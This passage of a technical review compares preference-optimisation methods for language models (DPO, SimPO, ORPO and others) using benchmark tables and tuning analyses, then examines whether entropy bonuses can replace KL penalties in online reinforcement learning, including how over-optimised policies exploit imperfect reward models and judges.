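| CPO | 28.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 25.1 |
| SimPO | 43.5 | 50.7 | 21.8 | 32.8 |
| IRPO | 40.0 | 48.3 | 12.9 | 28.1 |
| IRPO, length-normalised | 41.3 | 52.3 | 17.8 | 28.0 |

The length-normalised version beats DPO in every column and SimPO in only one. Jang and colleagues claim faster tuning as the advantage over SimPO. An IRPO run takes 3.7 hours including classifier training, compared with 1.5 for SimPO, but IRPO needs a search over only β. The full search took 11 hours for IRPO and 27 for SimPO.

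## Do reference-free methods match DPO when both are tuned?

On chat benchmarks, SimPO and a modified version of ORPO match DPO. The original SimPO paper reported that SimPO beat DPO by about four to six points on AlpacaEval 2, but the lead was less than one point in a 2026 comparison that searched more widely over β. SimPO does less well in mathematics, although one of the two main studies ran it with a β at least 20 times smaller than its developers recommend.

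### SimPO's lead in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO from four starting models. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

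The other reference-free methods did worse. CPO and ORPO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from every starting model, although both beat it on Arena-Hard from Mistral 7B Instruct. CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, which may have helped it on Arena-Hard.

Researchers who used similar recipes also mostly found SimPO ahead of DPO. *AlphaPO* reports a lead of 2.9 to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 across four settings, though DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard in two of them. SimPO training also moved Gemma-2-9B-it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, but that compares SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO.

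SimPO was tuned over a larger set of options than DPO. Meng and colleagues list three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. With four learning rates for each method, that allows 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO. The number of attempts alone can't explain much of SimPO's lead. If every setting were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as Zhou and colleagues found for DPO, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by only about 0.4 points on average.

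The β range for DPO is a bigger concern because its smallest value is 0.01. On the Mistral SFT model, Meng and colleagues themselves found that a smaller β could improve the AlpacaEval 2 score. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), which used similar starting models, ran DPO at 0.01 in all four of its settings. When the preferred value is the smallest in the range, a better one may lie below it.

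### A wider search for every method

For *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, then on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Most of them had also worked on TR-DPO. They tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

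The original ORPO has no β and combines supervised and preference training in one stage, so Gorbatovski and colleagues adapted it to this design by moving the supervised loss into a separate first stage and multiplying the log-odds by β. In a preliminary experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the effect of removing the supervised loss, using UltraFeedback for both stages and with ORPO's β still fixed at 1.

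| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO from the pre-trained model, with supervised loss | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO from the SFT model, with supervised loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO from the SFT model, without supervised loss | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO from the SFT model | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Without the supervised loss, ORPO scored more than ten points higher on AlpacaEval 2, about the same gain as SimPO had on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning β added another 3.5 points to ORPO's score in the main experiment. The ORPO in the next table therefore uses a different loss from the one Hong and colleagues published, so its scores are weak evidence of how the original performs.

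The table also includes five methods that keep the reference policy or change how the loss uses the two rewards. IPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO use the same log-ratios as DPO, while ASFT uses ORPO's odds. IPO pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. The table shows standard deviations after ± for AlpacaEval 2 and confidence intervals in brackets for Arena-Hard.

| Method | 3B: AlpacaEval 2 | 3B: Arena-Hard | 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | 8B: Arena-Hard |
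|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) |
| DPO | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 6.8 | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | 11.2 ± 0.6 | 6.8 | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | 10.6 ± 0.4 | 6.4 | 27.7 ± 0.8 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO, modified | 10.7 ± 0.5 | 6.6 | 28.3 ± 0.7 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 ± 0.5 | 6.0 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 5.1 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) |
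| Cal-DPO | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 ± 0.8 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) |

On the 3B model, DPO leads both reference-free methods on AlpacaEval 2 by less than a point. On the 8B model, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points and ORPO leads it by 1.4. Neither lead exceeds 1.4 standard deviations if the errors are independent. The Arena-Hard intervals also overlap. ORPO's lead over DPO is larger in raw win rate, at 28.6 to 23.7, which suggests it writes longer answers.

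DPO did best at β = 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below the smallest value that Meng and colleagues tried. Their Llama 3 8B experiment used the same two datasets, so we can roughly compare gains over the SFT model. DPO gained 12.0 points in their experiment and 16.6 with the wider search, while SimPO gained 15.8 and 17.4. The models and other settings differ, but we would expect DPO to show the larger increase if the earlier search had left it undertuned.

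The wider search instead tried more settings for DPO than for SimPO. On the 8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried six values of β with three learning rates each for DPO, or 18 settings. For SimPO they tried seven values of β with one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β, on the grounds that Meng and colleagues had already tuned SimPO on the same data. SimPO might therefore have gained a little more from a full search, though DPO's best learning rate was the highest one tried, so DPO might have gained too.

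Liu and colleagues' Mistral model got much worse at β = 0.005, the value that gave good results in these runs, but they trained for three epochs instead of one. At a small β, extra epochs can move the policy much further from where it started. The best β probably depends on the length of training as much as on the model.

A summarisation test was too easy to separate DPO, SimPO and ORPO. For 500 forum posts, GPT-4o compared summaries from Llama 3.2 3B with those in the dataset. The SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons, DPO 91.2%, SimPO 91.6% and ORPO 90.2%. DPO and SimPO differ by only two posts.

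Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of supervised training before the preference stage, from 1% of UltraChat to all of it. With 5–10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full dataset. With very little supervised data, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. This is surprising, because a poorly trained SFT model is a poor reference policy. A weak starting model may need more protection from drifting. The tuning may also explain the result, because every run used settings chosen for an SFT model trained on all the data, and those settings may suit some losses better than others when the starting model is weak.

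### Comparing two responses or scoring each one alone

The larger gaps on the 8B model separate two kinds of loss. Pairwise losses, which include those of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Pointwise losses raise the reward of the better response and lower that of the worse one separately. ASFT is the pointwise counterpart of the modified ORPO:

L_ASFT = −log σ( β log odds(y_w|x) ) − log σ( −β log odds(y_l|x) )

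ORPO and ASFT use the same reward, yet ASFT scored 7.4 points lower on both benchmarks. The pointwise methods that use DPO's log-ratios scored about 3.6 points lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Switching from DPO's ratio to ORPO's odds while keeping the loss pairwise changed the score by only 1.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters more than the choice of reward.

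They attribute this to instructions that raise or lower the rewards of both responses together. Suppose the rewards, with β included, are 4 and 3 for one pair and 0.5 and −0.5 for another. The better response leads by 1 in both, so a pairwise loss gives each pair a weight of 0.27. A pointwise loss pushes the responses in the second pair apart with equal weights of 0.38. In the first pair, it raises the better response with a weight of 0.02 and lowers the worse one with a weight of 0.95, even though the ranking is already right. Much of the training then removes an offset that carries no information about which response people prefer.

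DPO's derivation also supports this. A pointwise loss doesn't cancel the β log Z(x) term, so the policy has to fit a different offset for each instruction.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with very small neural networks on artificial data, where they could add the same offset to both responses for half of the prompts. In an earlier version of that experiment, pairwise and pointwise losses ranked responses about equally well with the smallest networks, but pairwise losses ranked them better with larger networks. Similarly, the two kinds of loss were hard to tell apart in the language models at 3B but clearly different at 8B. However, small networks and language models have little in common, and two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

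### Mathematics, where no judge is needed

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, which removes the biases of a judge model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and tested them on six sets of problems, including GSM8K. They searched a much wider range of SimPO settings this time, with at least 11 values of β, six ratios of γ to β and four learning rates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

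| Method | 7B: average of six | 7B: GSM8K | 14B: average of six | 14B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 22.2 | 66.8 | 24.0 | 71.6 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 83.0 | 32.8 | 87.3 |
| SimPO | 28.9 | 78.9 | 31.5 | 85.9 |
| ORPO, modified | 29.7 | 83.0 | 32.8 | 86.9 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 29.4 | 82.7 | 31.0 | 87.6 |
| Forward-KL score, pairwise | 26.7 | 78.3 | 28.4 | 82.2 |

SimPO trails DPO by 1.3 points on average at both sizes. The standard deviation across seeds is below half a point for both methods, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of a reference policy is also unlikely to explain it, because ORPO has none either and equals DPO at 14B. Much of SimPO's deficit at 14B comes from one test set, MinervaMath, where its accuracy was 18.2% and DPO's was 23.7%. SimPO's best β was 20 at both sizes, the largest value in the search, so a larger one might have helped.

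The last row is an exception to the claim that the reward matters less than the kind of loss. Its reward, −β p_ref(y|x)/p_θ(y|x), comes from a version of DPO with a different divergence. At 7B, replacing DPO's log-ratio with this reward lowered the score by 3.4 points, while making the new loss pointwise lowered it by only another 0.3. A badly chosen reward can therefore do more harm than a pointwise loss. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that DPO's ratio, ORPO's odds and SimPO's average log-probability are close substitutes in a pairwise loss.

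### Does SimPO overtake DPO as models grow?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found a more dramatic pattern on GSM8K. Li trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on pairs of solutions the models generated for the GSM8K training problems. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Model size | Before training | Supervised only | DPO | SimPO |
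|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

A separate experiment compared 20 losses at 1.5B, with five runs per loss. DPO scored 49.8% and SimPO 38.2%, nearly the same as in the other experiment. Li concludes that SimPO is the worst of these methods on small models and the best at 7B.

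The setting of β makes the results on small models hard to interpret. Li says the 20-loss experiment used each method's published defaults, but the appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and found that 10 was better in some cases. With the settings in Li's appendix, a pair's weight falls to one half when the better response leads by γ/β = 5 units of log-probability per token. To reach that lead, the better response's tokens would have to be about 148 times as probable as the worse response's, by geometric mean. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the worse response's tokens would have to average less than 0.7%.

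A model could reach that target only if it stopped producing anything like its own earlier wrong solutions. The next table compares the weights with those for β = 2 and γ = 1, the values Meng and colleagues used for the Llama 3 SFT model.

| Lead of the better response, per token | Weight at β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
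| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

At β = 0.1, the weight on a pair hardly changes as the model learns it. Apart from the division by length, SimPO then becomes almost the same as the unweighted update that caused models to degenerate in Rafailov and colleagues' tests. Right and wrong solutions to the same problem also share much of their text, so continually lowering the probability of the wrong one could damage steps that both contain. The poor scores on small models may therefore reflect this value of β more than SimPO itself.

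That doesn't explain why the same β produced the best score at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size, because LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B. But LoRA might have limited the damage at 7B, where there was no full training run to compare it with. The 3B results also measure formatting more than mathematics. Before training, the 3B model scored 62.9% under a lenient rule for finding the answer in its output, but only 10.7% under the strict rule that the table uses.

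SimPO's lead at 7B is only 2.0 points, or 26 of the 1,319 test problems. Because of a bug, every supervised and preference run saw the data in the same order, so repeated runs gave identical results and can't be used to estimate how much scores normally vary. Sampling of the test problems alone gives the lead a standard error of about 1.4 points, if the two methods' errors are independent. Formatting also matters, since SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points above its lenient score.

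Other reference-free methods in the experiment with 20 losses included ORPO, which reached 53.9%, and CPO, which reached 51.4%. Both scored above DPO's 49.8%, but neither difference was significant after a correction for the 19 comparisons. Both methods normally include a supervised loss, and supervised training alone reached 54.4% at this size. In school mathematics, learning from correct solutions may help more than comparing them with wrong ones. These results do not carry over directly to open-ended instructions, where few questions have a single correct answer. The differences did not even carry over to the harder MATH benchmark, where SimPO scored 26.7% at 1.5B and DPO 26.5%.

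### Why do the comparisons disagree?

The learning rate can matter more than the choice of method. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it changed SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by up to 15 points, more than twice SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the original paper. A study that fixes one learning rate for all methods could therefore rank them in either order.

SimPO's best β also varies more between starting models than DPO's. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used a β of 2 for SimPO on SFT models and 10 on Instruct models, but kept DPO's β at 0.01 for both. This may be why SimPO sometimes does badly when researchers reuse settings on a new model. In Lan and colleagues' tests, for example, DPO improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while SimPO made it slightly worse. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO did far better than DPO on a Qwen2.5 7B SFT model but not on the Instruct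 version.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) shows that a method can do badly on one model but not on another. It averages scores over eight kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and writing.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |

ORPO matches DPO on the first model, but its score collapses on the second. A drop that large looks more like a failed training run than a general weakness of the loss. DPO and SimPO are within 0.2 points of each other on both models, and neither improves on the starting model for SmolLM-3B.

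The source of the responses seems to matter less. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.4 and 3.8 points when other models had written the responses, and 5.3 and 4.4 points when the starting model had written them. The lead on Arena-Hard shrank more, from 6.2 and 7.5 points to 4.7 and 1.2. But the starting models changed along with the responses, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

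The size of the lead also depends on the judge. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, tuned SimPO's lead over DPO was about half as large with Llama-3-70B as the judge as with GPT-4 Turbo, and its lead over length-normalised DPO disappeared. This makes it hard to attribute SimPO's remaining lead to its lack of a reference policy.

### What does dropping the reference policy save?

If quality is about equal, the choice could depend on training time and memory. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took roughly 20% less time than a simple implementation of DPO and used about 10% less memory per GPU with Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs.

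A rough calculation gives similar figures. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which computes the probabilities. If a forward pass counts as one unit, SimPO needs three units for each pair and DPO needs four, because DPO also runs a forward pass through the reference policy. SimPO therefore saves 25% of the computation. Training with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen copy of the model takes two. The reference policy therefore adds about an eighth to that memory, and a smaller share once intermediate results are included.

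Most of this saving disappears if developers compute the reference scores once and reuse them in later epochs and runs. A single one-epoch run still needs the full extra forward pass. Over three epochs, DPO needs ten units per pair and SimPO needs nine. In a search over 18 one-epoch runs, DPO needs 55 and SimPO needs 54, a difference of less than 2%.

Tuning SimPO's extra parameter, γ, can take more compute than running DPO's reference policy. Tuning γ as well as β multiplies the number of runs, and searching the full ranges that Meng and colleagues list would take four times as many runs for SimPO as for DPO. Developers who already know good settings for their model avoid these extra runs.

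The saving would be largest when the model's weights take up most of the memory, as they often do with LoRA. But with LoRA, DPO needs no second copy if the reference policy is the starting model, because switching off the added matrices restores that model. Stored scores stop being useful if the reference policy changes during training, as in TR-DPO, or if the responses are new at every step.

Two prominent open recipes have kept the reference policy. Tülu 3 compared several losses and chose length-normalised DPO, and the Olmo 3 recipe still includes a DPO stage. Length normalisation is also SimPO's most useful component, and length-normalised DPO has no target margin to tune.

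## Does an entropy bonus work when the model trains on its own samples?

So far, an entropy bonus has not reliably replaced the KL penalty in online training, where the model learns from its own responses. Çağatan and Akgün found that, at learning rates where models with a KL penalty trained stably, models with the bonus often got worse. In the stable runs with the smallest model, leaving the bonus out worked about as well. Other researchers have trained with neither the bonus nor the penalty, mostly using rewards that a program can check.

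### From recorded pairs to new responses

DPO, SimPO and the other methods compared above are offline, meaning they learn from responses collected before training. In online training, the policy generates new responses at every step. A reward model or a checking program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Online training makes it easier for the policy to learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking or over-optimisation.

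If the posterior reward corresponds to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, that objective can also be run online. Çağatan and Akgün did this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which learned to summarise forum posts. Their algorithm, RLOO, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. They compared two rewards:

KL penalty: r(x, y) − β [log p_θ(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x)]

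Entropy bonus: r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log p_θ(y|x)

Here r is the reward model's score. Dividing the bonus by length makes the experiment a close online counterpart of SimPO. RLOO treats the whole reward as a fixed number during each update, so an unrestricted policy stops changing when every response to a prompt has the same total reward. The same condition defines SimPO's ideal policy, apart from the target margin.

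### Results by model size

Çağatan and Akgün tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against the dataset's own.

| Model | Learning rate | Result with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimised at every coefficient |
| 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable, and better than the SFT model |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Over-optimised, and no better than the SFT model |
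| 6.9B | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimised |
| 6.9B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

With a KL penalty, training was stable for all three models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In the stable 1B runs, setting the entropy bonus coefficient to zero gave similar win rates, so the low learning rate, rather than the bonus, probably kept training stable. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during over-optimised ones.

The failure at 2.8B is hard to interpret because both the smaller and the larger model trained stably at 10⁻⁷. The 2.8B model failed at all six coefficients, but each setting had only one run, so Çağatan and Akgün cannot fully separate an effect of size from chance. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the summaries had at most 53 tokens. The researchers tried to add a dialogue task but failed because they could not get DPO to beat the SFT model on it.

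### What pulls the policy back?

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to a restoring force in the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy and pulls it back. The entropy term does the opposite for an individual response, since it adds more reward as the response becomes less probable under the policy.

Like an entropy bonus, the KL penalty contains −β log p_θ(y|x), which raises the reward for responses that are improbable under the policy. The penalty's other term, β log p_ref(y|x), counteracts this by lowering the reward for text that the SFT model would rarely write.

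Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of bad summary. The table compares the KL penalty (β = 0.05) with the entropy bonus (β = 0.5) for 50-token responses.

| Response | log p_ref(y\|x) | log p_θ(y\|x) | KL term | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | −50 | −50 | 0 | +0.5 |
| One bad summary, produced often | −200 | −20 | −9 | +0.2 |
| One of many different bad summaries | −200 | −150 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

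The entropy term slightly discourages the policy from repeating one bad summary, but it rewards producing many different bad summaries, each of them improbable, more than writing ordinary ones. The KL term lowers the reward both for repeating one bad summary and for producing many. The entropy objective therefore pulls the policy towards random text, which is the uniform reference policy from the derivation, instead of towards the SFT model.

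Measurements of drift fit this account. The divergence between successive policies stayed bounded with the KL penalty but kept growing with the entropy bonus, even at much lower learning rates and in runs that looked healthy early on. Total divergence from the SFT model was a poor warning sign, because the 2.8B model was severely over-optimised at levels of divergence where the 1B and 6.9B models were not.

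### Two checks on the explanation

Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy term to test whether any change to the reward would cause the same instability. With the 1B model, penalising entropy prevented over-optimisation at 10⁻⁶, the learning rate at which the bonus had failed. Coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 gave stable training, and 0.05 matched the KL penalty's win rates. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak, and values of 0.2 or more stalled learning.

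No coefficient worked at 2.8B, where small ones stalled learning and large ones led to over-optimisation. This is the reverse of the pattern at 1B. The restoring-force argument does not predict this reversal, which may be noise because these are single runs.

The sign reversal shows that a term as small as the main experiment's bonus can affect training, which partly answers the objection that the bonus was too weak for a fair test. For a 53-token summary, even the largest coefficient changes the reward by only 0.009 per unit of log-probability, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. But the reversed term stabilised the 1B model at a tenth of that largest coefficient. A much larger bonus remains untested.

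The second check tightened clipping, a standard safeguard that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. Lowering the limit at 2.8B from 20% to 0.01% did not prevent the growing drift or the eventual over-optimisation. Many small updates can still add up to responses that the reward model overrates.

### Why does SimPO work offline?

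Çağatan and Akgün suggest that two features of offline training replace the reference policy. The recorded responses keep training close to text that the preferences cover, and SimPO's fixed target margin takes the place of DPO's reference margin. To support the second point, they show that the average reference margin in each batch stayed within a narrow range when they trained Pythia 1B with DPO. But averages hide differences between pairs. Yang and colleagues measured large differences between pairs, although on a different model and task.

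SimPO's target margin is unlikely to be what makes training stable. When Meng and colleagues removed the margin, SimPO still improved both starting models substantially. In Çağatan and Akgün's own offline tests on Pythia 1B, SimPO over-optimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with every margin they tried, and larger margins made the problem worse, but it trained well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Offline and online training look similar at 1B. Without a reference policy, both fail at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and work at a lower one. The evidence that they differ is mainly the online failures at 2.8B, where there is no matching SimPO run.

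Entropy appears only in SimPO's derivation, whereas in online training the policy receives an entropy bonus for its own responses at every step. SimPO's success therefore gives little reason to expect the bonus to help online.

### Longer responses increase the risk

*TRE* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) tested an entropy bonus on newer models, Qwen2.5 Instruct with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) and UltraFeedback instructions. Results for MATH and Countdown are the percentage of problems solved, and results for UltraFeedback are scores from a learned reward model.

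| Model and task | Before training | PPO | PPO + entropy bonus | PPO + restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 51.1 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 2.5 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| 1.5B, UltraFeedback | 0.00 | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.88 |
| 7B, MATH | 71.4 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 7B, Countdown | 31.7 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 2.07 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 3.03 |

The ordinary bonus made almost no difference at 7B and slightly lowered all three results at 1.5B. The harm grew with response length. On Countdown, a small bonus helped when responses were limited to 32 tokens, but not when the limit was 512. At the longer limit, a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64.1% to about zero.

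Huang and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of unsuitable tokens in the vocabulary. The bonus gives each of them slightly more probability, and the small risks accumulate. If the chance of sampling an unsuitable token is 0.1% at each step, a 32-token response avoids them all 97% of the time, a 512-token response 60% of the time, and an 8,192-token response 0.03% of the time.

The restricted bonus rewards variety only among the most probable tokens that together have 99% of the probability. This removes most of the incentive to produce gibberish, and the bonus improved on plain PPO in all six cases. But the UltraFeedback result doesn't show that it prevents reward hacking, because training and evaluation used the same reward model.

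Other work also finds the ordinary bonus difficult to tune. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made the entropy of a 7B mathematics model explode by step 40, while 0.001 did not. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why the bonus may not help when very many responses are possible and few are good. Its proposed remedy also measures entropy over a smaller set of tokens.

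### Training online with neither term

Many recent reasoning models train online without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* why this can be safe. A program that checks mathematical answers applies the same rule to every response, so it stays accurate as the policy drifts, unlike a learned reward model.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports stable PPO training at several model sizes without a KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists several other projects that dropped the penalty. In one of them, Skywork-OR1, the penalty held the policy so close to the reference that progress on competition mathematics stalled. Two other projects kept the penalty and still reported large improvements.

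Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of reward in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with no regularisation, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation needs no reference policy and penalises large gradients to steer training towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward. The first four rows show accuracy on school mathematics, and the last three show win rates against reference answers to general instructions.

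| Source of reward | Model | Before | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Checking program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| LLM judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| LLM judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
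| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty helped every time with a judge or a learned reward model, but with a checking program it brought no benefit and clearly hurt the smaller model. In these experiments, models without regularisation learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. The collapse to 1.9% happened even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt.

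Gradient regularisation did best in every row, so an online method can do without a reference policy even when the reward is imperfect, but an entropy bonus doesn't seem to be the right substitute for one. The models were small, though, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could also favour stable but wrong solutions.

Training can become unstable even with a reliable reward. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B Qwen model on Countdown with GRPO, an algorithm that, like RLOO, compares responses to the same prompt. With two updates per batch of responses, training was stable with clipping and unstable without it. With one update per batch, clipping never takes effect, because the policy being updated is still the one that generated the responses. The runs with one update eventually collapsed.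 Adding a small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, but skipping responses whose tokens were already very probable did.

Clipping therefore matters even with a checkable reward, although it did not prevent the failure of the 2.8B model that Çağatan and Akgün trained with a learned reward. Whether clipping is needed also depends on the algorithm, since a GRPO variant that makes smaller updates remained stable for 300 steps without it.

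*Olmo 3* (2025) is the closest example to general instruction fine-tuning, and its reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty. It combines checkable rewards with scores from an LLM judge, on about 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat. For the 7B reasoning model, this stage raised accuracy on a test of precise instruction-following from 75.9% to 88.2% and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 50.6 to 52.1. The 32B model was still improving after 2,300 steps. The judge did not cause the kind of collapse that Ackermann and colleagues saw, possibly because many of the rewards were checkable. But the policy had already been trained with DPO, and without a matching run that kept the penalty, the results don't show whether dropping it helped.

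Dropping the KL penalty can also damage abilities that a reward for correct answers doesn't measure. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, training without the penalty gave better reasoning results at most steps but consistently worse results on general benchmarks. The penalty can help preserve other abilities because it discourages changes to any behaviour that appears in the model's responses during training.
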